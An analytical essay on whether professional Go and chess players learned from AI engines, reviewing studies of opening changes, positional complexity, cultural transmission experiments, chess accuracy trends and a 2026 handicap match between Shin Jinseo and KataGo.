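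Many changes also come too late in the game for Beheim's main measure to detect. Breaking off a corner sequence early to play elsewhere, as KataGo often does, leaves the first two moves unchanged. Beheim also mapped 6,000 games by their first 50 moves, with similar games close together, and no new clusters appeared after AlphaGo. However, the clusters mostly reflect the first three moves, so the map could easily miss a new way of playing move 20.

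This helps reconcile his results with those of Shin and colleagues. They used the same collection of game records, but their measure of novelty responds to every move in a sequence. Players seem to have kept the familiar starting moves and changed what they did afterwards. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier replay of 300 years of human games that also points to real adoption. Human moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often over the centuries, and the match rate rose steeply from 2017.

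### More complicated positions

AI may also have changed the kind of game that professionals are willing to play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point and use KataGo to estimate how this changes the expected ownership of each group and disputed area. They link two parts whose expected ownership repeatedly changes together or in opposite directions. They also account for distance and for how vulnerable the groups are.

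They then calculate the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows when many groups affect each other. It is 0.5 for two groups joined by a link of strength 0.5, and 1 for three groups with links of that strength between every pair.

In professional games, this measure of tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then stayed high. The researchers see this as a gradual move towards the engines' style. A check with Leela Zero supported KataGo's ownership predictions.

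The rise began too early for superhuman programs to have caused all of it. The researchers point to weaker programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But Bilalić and colleagues put Crazy Stone's rating at about 2000, when the best human players were near 4000, so it seems unlikely to have taught professionals anything about strategy. The spread of online play is at least as plausible a cause, and the trend may have continued after 2016 for reasons unrelated to AI.

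Higher tension also doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have even more of it, because beginners start many fights close together. In balanced positions, human players' error rate rises steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rate stays low. Professionals may have adopted a style that suits engines better than people. If so, they now face harder decisions, and their average move quality could understate what they have learned.

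### Passing a machine's solution on

A player can learn something from an engine and still fail to pass it on. Brinkmann and colleagues studied this in the laboratory with 177 people and a simple puzzle. Participants saw six nodes connected by arrows worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. They watched the previous player's route, then had 15 seconds to enter their own eight moves.

People tend to reject a route that starts with a large loss, even if later gains make up for it. For example, a loss of 100 points followed by two gains of 140 gives 180, while three gains of 20 give only 60. Researchers created an algorithm with the opposite tendency and adjusted it to score about as well as a person overall, so it was not superhuman.

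They used 800 networks and ran two chains of eight players on each. One chain consisted only of people, and in the other the algorithm took second place. Half of the networks rewarded the usual human caution, and half punished it. The following figures are for the networks that punished it:

| Position in the chain | Extra points compared with chains of people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First person after the algorithm | 30.8 | 8.0 |
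| Second person after it | 13.2 | 7.9 |
| Later people | −2.5 | 5.1 |

On these networks, people normally gained about 4 points from one position in the chain to the next, so the algorithm's help was worth roughly eight times that gain. But the benefit had disappeared by the third person. People didn't know whether a route came from a person or an algorithm, but when routes had equal scores, they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's routes. They seem to have disliked the large losses in those routes, because they also copied fewer moves from human routes with large losses.

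This suggests that useful machine ideas can die out if they conflict with people's instincts. Professional Go differs, however, because players have hours to study a move, can use the engine to see why a natural reply fails, and see its recommendations every day. In a simulation, Brinkmann and colleagues found that including algorithms throughout the chain could sustain the improvement. The gains since 2016 may therefore depend partly on continued access to engines. One could test this with students who learn only from human teachers and never use an engine themselves.

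### Chess before and after AlphaZero

Chess players had studied with engines long before AlphaZero. Gaessler and Piezunka compared players in West Germany, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, with players in the Soviet Union, who had no similar access. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the West Germans improved more, but the computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines. The two countries differed in many other ways, and the Soviet Union already had excellent training, so its players may have had less room to improve. The finding that only weaker players benefited is more informative, because differences between the countries don't easily explain it.

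Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021. For each year, they chose the 20 highest-rated players overall, the 20 highest-rated under 20 and the 20 highest-rated over 65. Half of the moves were by these players and half by their opponents. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game, which elite players usually know by heart, and everything after move 60.

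The best players' accuracy began to rise in the mid-1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s and fell in 2020 and 2021. The researchers found no clear sudden change in this group after neural-network engines appeared. The best juniors did improve suddenly around 1999, when strong engines on home computers and game collections on the internet became widely available. The data can't show which mattered more. The oldest group improved from the mid-2010s, but this began before the new engines appeared, and its early data are sparse.

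Over the whole period from 1985 to 2021, the best players' accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. This is weak evidence of learning, because almost any two things that rose over those years will be correlated. The study's introduction states that the best players improved markedly in the late 2010s, but its results contradict this.

AlphaZero may have taught chess players something even though no effect is visible in the data. DeepMind released only ten of AlphaZero's chess games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. Leela Chess Zero appeared in 2018, so players had at most a few years to learn from the new engines before the data end. The pandemic disrupted the last two of those years, and faster games were becoming more common. These limitations could hide a real effect of moderate size.

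### Did chess players adopt AlphaZero's ideas?

Magnus Carlsen gives the clearest personal account of learning from the machines. In June 2019, he called AlphaZero his "hero" and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He was then in the middle of a 125-game unbeaten run against top opponents, which lasted from July 2018 to October 2020. During this run, he often gave up pieces or pawns for long-term activity.

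His measured accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career but below its peak in the early 2010s. So either the new style didn't make his moves more accurate, or it led to positions in which accurate moves were harder for both players to find. Such positions could still have improved his results if his opponents found them even harder than he did. He won only 42 of the 125 games in his unbeaten run and drew the other 83, so the run is also evidence of very solid defence.

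Chess players may have had less to adopt in the opening. Beheim notes that AlphaZero learned on its own to play many of the usual human first moves, in roughly the same proportions as people do. Human chess openings also seem to have changed only gradually since then.

AlphaZero's games were released in stages, so researchers could test more specifically whether grandmasters imitated them. They could count how often grandmasters advanced the rook's pawn towards the enemy king before December 2017, in 2018, and after the later, larger release. A rise after each release would suggest imitation, especially if players who said they had studied the games adopted the move first. If the rise began before 2017, ordinary engines or fashion would be more likely causes.

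### Why Go changed more than chess

The most convincing explanation for the difference is that Go players could learn from a program stronger than themselves for the first time, while chess players had been able to do so for more than a decade. According to estimates given by Bilalić and colleagues, the best Go program before AlphaGo and its successors was far weaker than professionals, and the new programs were more than 1,000 Elo points stronger than them. In chess, engines were already about 200 points above the best players, and the new ones added fewer than 30. By the Elo formula, a gain of 30 points raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to only about 54%. The explanation also fits the finding that chess computers helped only players weaker than the machines.

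Differences between the studies may also explain part of the contrast. Shin and colleagues graded the opening and early middle part of Go games, where players can prepare most easily with an engine. Bilalić and colleagues excluded each side's first ten moves, where a chess player would use much of that preparation. The Go studies also covered a wide range of professionals, while the main chess group contained only 20 people a year. Some of them already had an accuracy of 97% over a year, which left little room for improvement.

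Researchers could settle much of this by applying the same method to both games. They would need to grade the opening and the later moves separately, follow the same players over time, and include players of a similar range of strength in each game. If Go players improved only in the opening and chess players improved there too, the two games would be more alike than they appear from the published results.

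### The match in Seoul

The result of a match against a machine doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a move, so it avoids the circularity of grading moves with an engine. In the July 2026 match against KataGo, the top-ranked Shin Jinseo took black with two handicap stones in all three games.

Shin Jin-seo took a two-stone handicap in each of three games against KataGo. 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) reports that he lost the first by resignation on 17 July. He won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July, and IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game at that handicap. He won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July.

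The time rules also favoured him. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

Shin Jinseo changed his strategy after the first game. In the second, he chose a long corner sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that the plan had worked, though he had thought he was losing in the middle of the game. In the third, he mostly avoided fighting and built a large area at the top and centre, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

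With two stones, he started the third game 18.5 points ahead and had an estimated 99% chance of winning. Because KataGo learns mainly from self-play, this estimate applies to games between equally strong players. If he also started the second game 18.5 points ahead, KataGo made up 14 points in that game and 7 in the third. These numbers may overstate the difference in skill, since a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to avoid risk. They also leave out the first game, in which KataGo overcame the entire handicap.

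The match therefore suggests that, under these conditions, the best human may be around two stones weaker than KataGo. It doesn't show that Shin Jinseo could win an even game, and PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. With two wins in three, the 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning a game with a two-stone handicap runs from about 9% to 99%.

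It is even harder to tell how much Shin Jinseo had learned from engines. South Korea's *Chosun Ilbo* newspaper, cited by 观察者网, considered his wins significant because KataGo had previously dominated professionals given a two-stone handicap. But those results came from other players, and a different version of KataGo, faster hardware or more time per move could also change the result. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie played AlphaGo without a handicap, so their matches don't provide a baseline either.

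To measure human progress, organisers could keep one version of KataGo unchanged and have leading professionals play it every few years with the same handicap, hardware and time limits. Each series would need dozens of games, and the players would have to avoid known tricks such as the ring attack. If professionals won more often in later series, that would show they had become stronger against a fixed opponent, without relying on an engine's evaluation of their moves.
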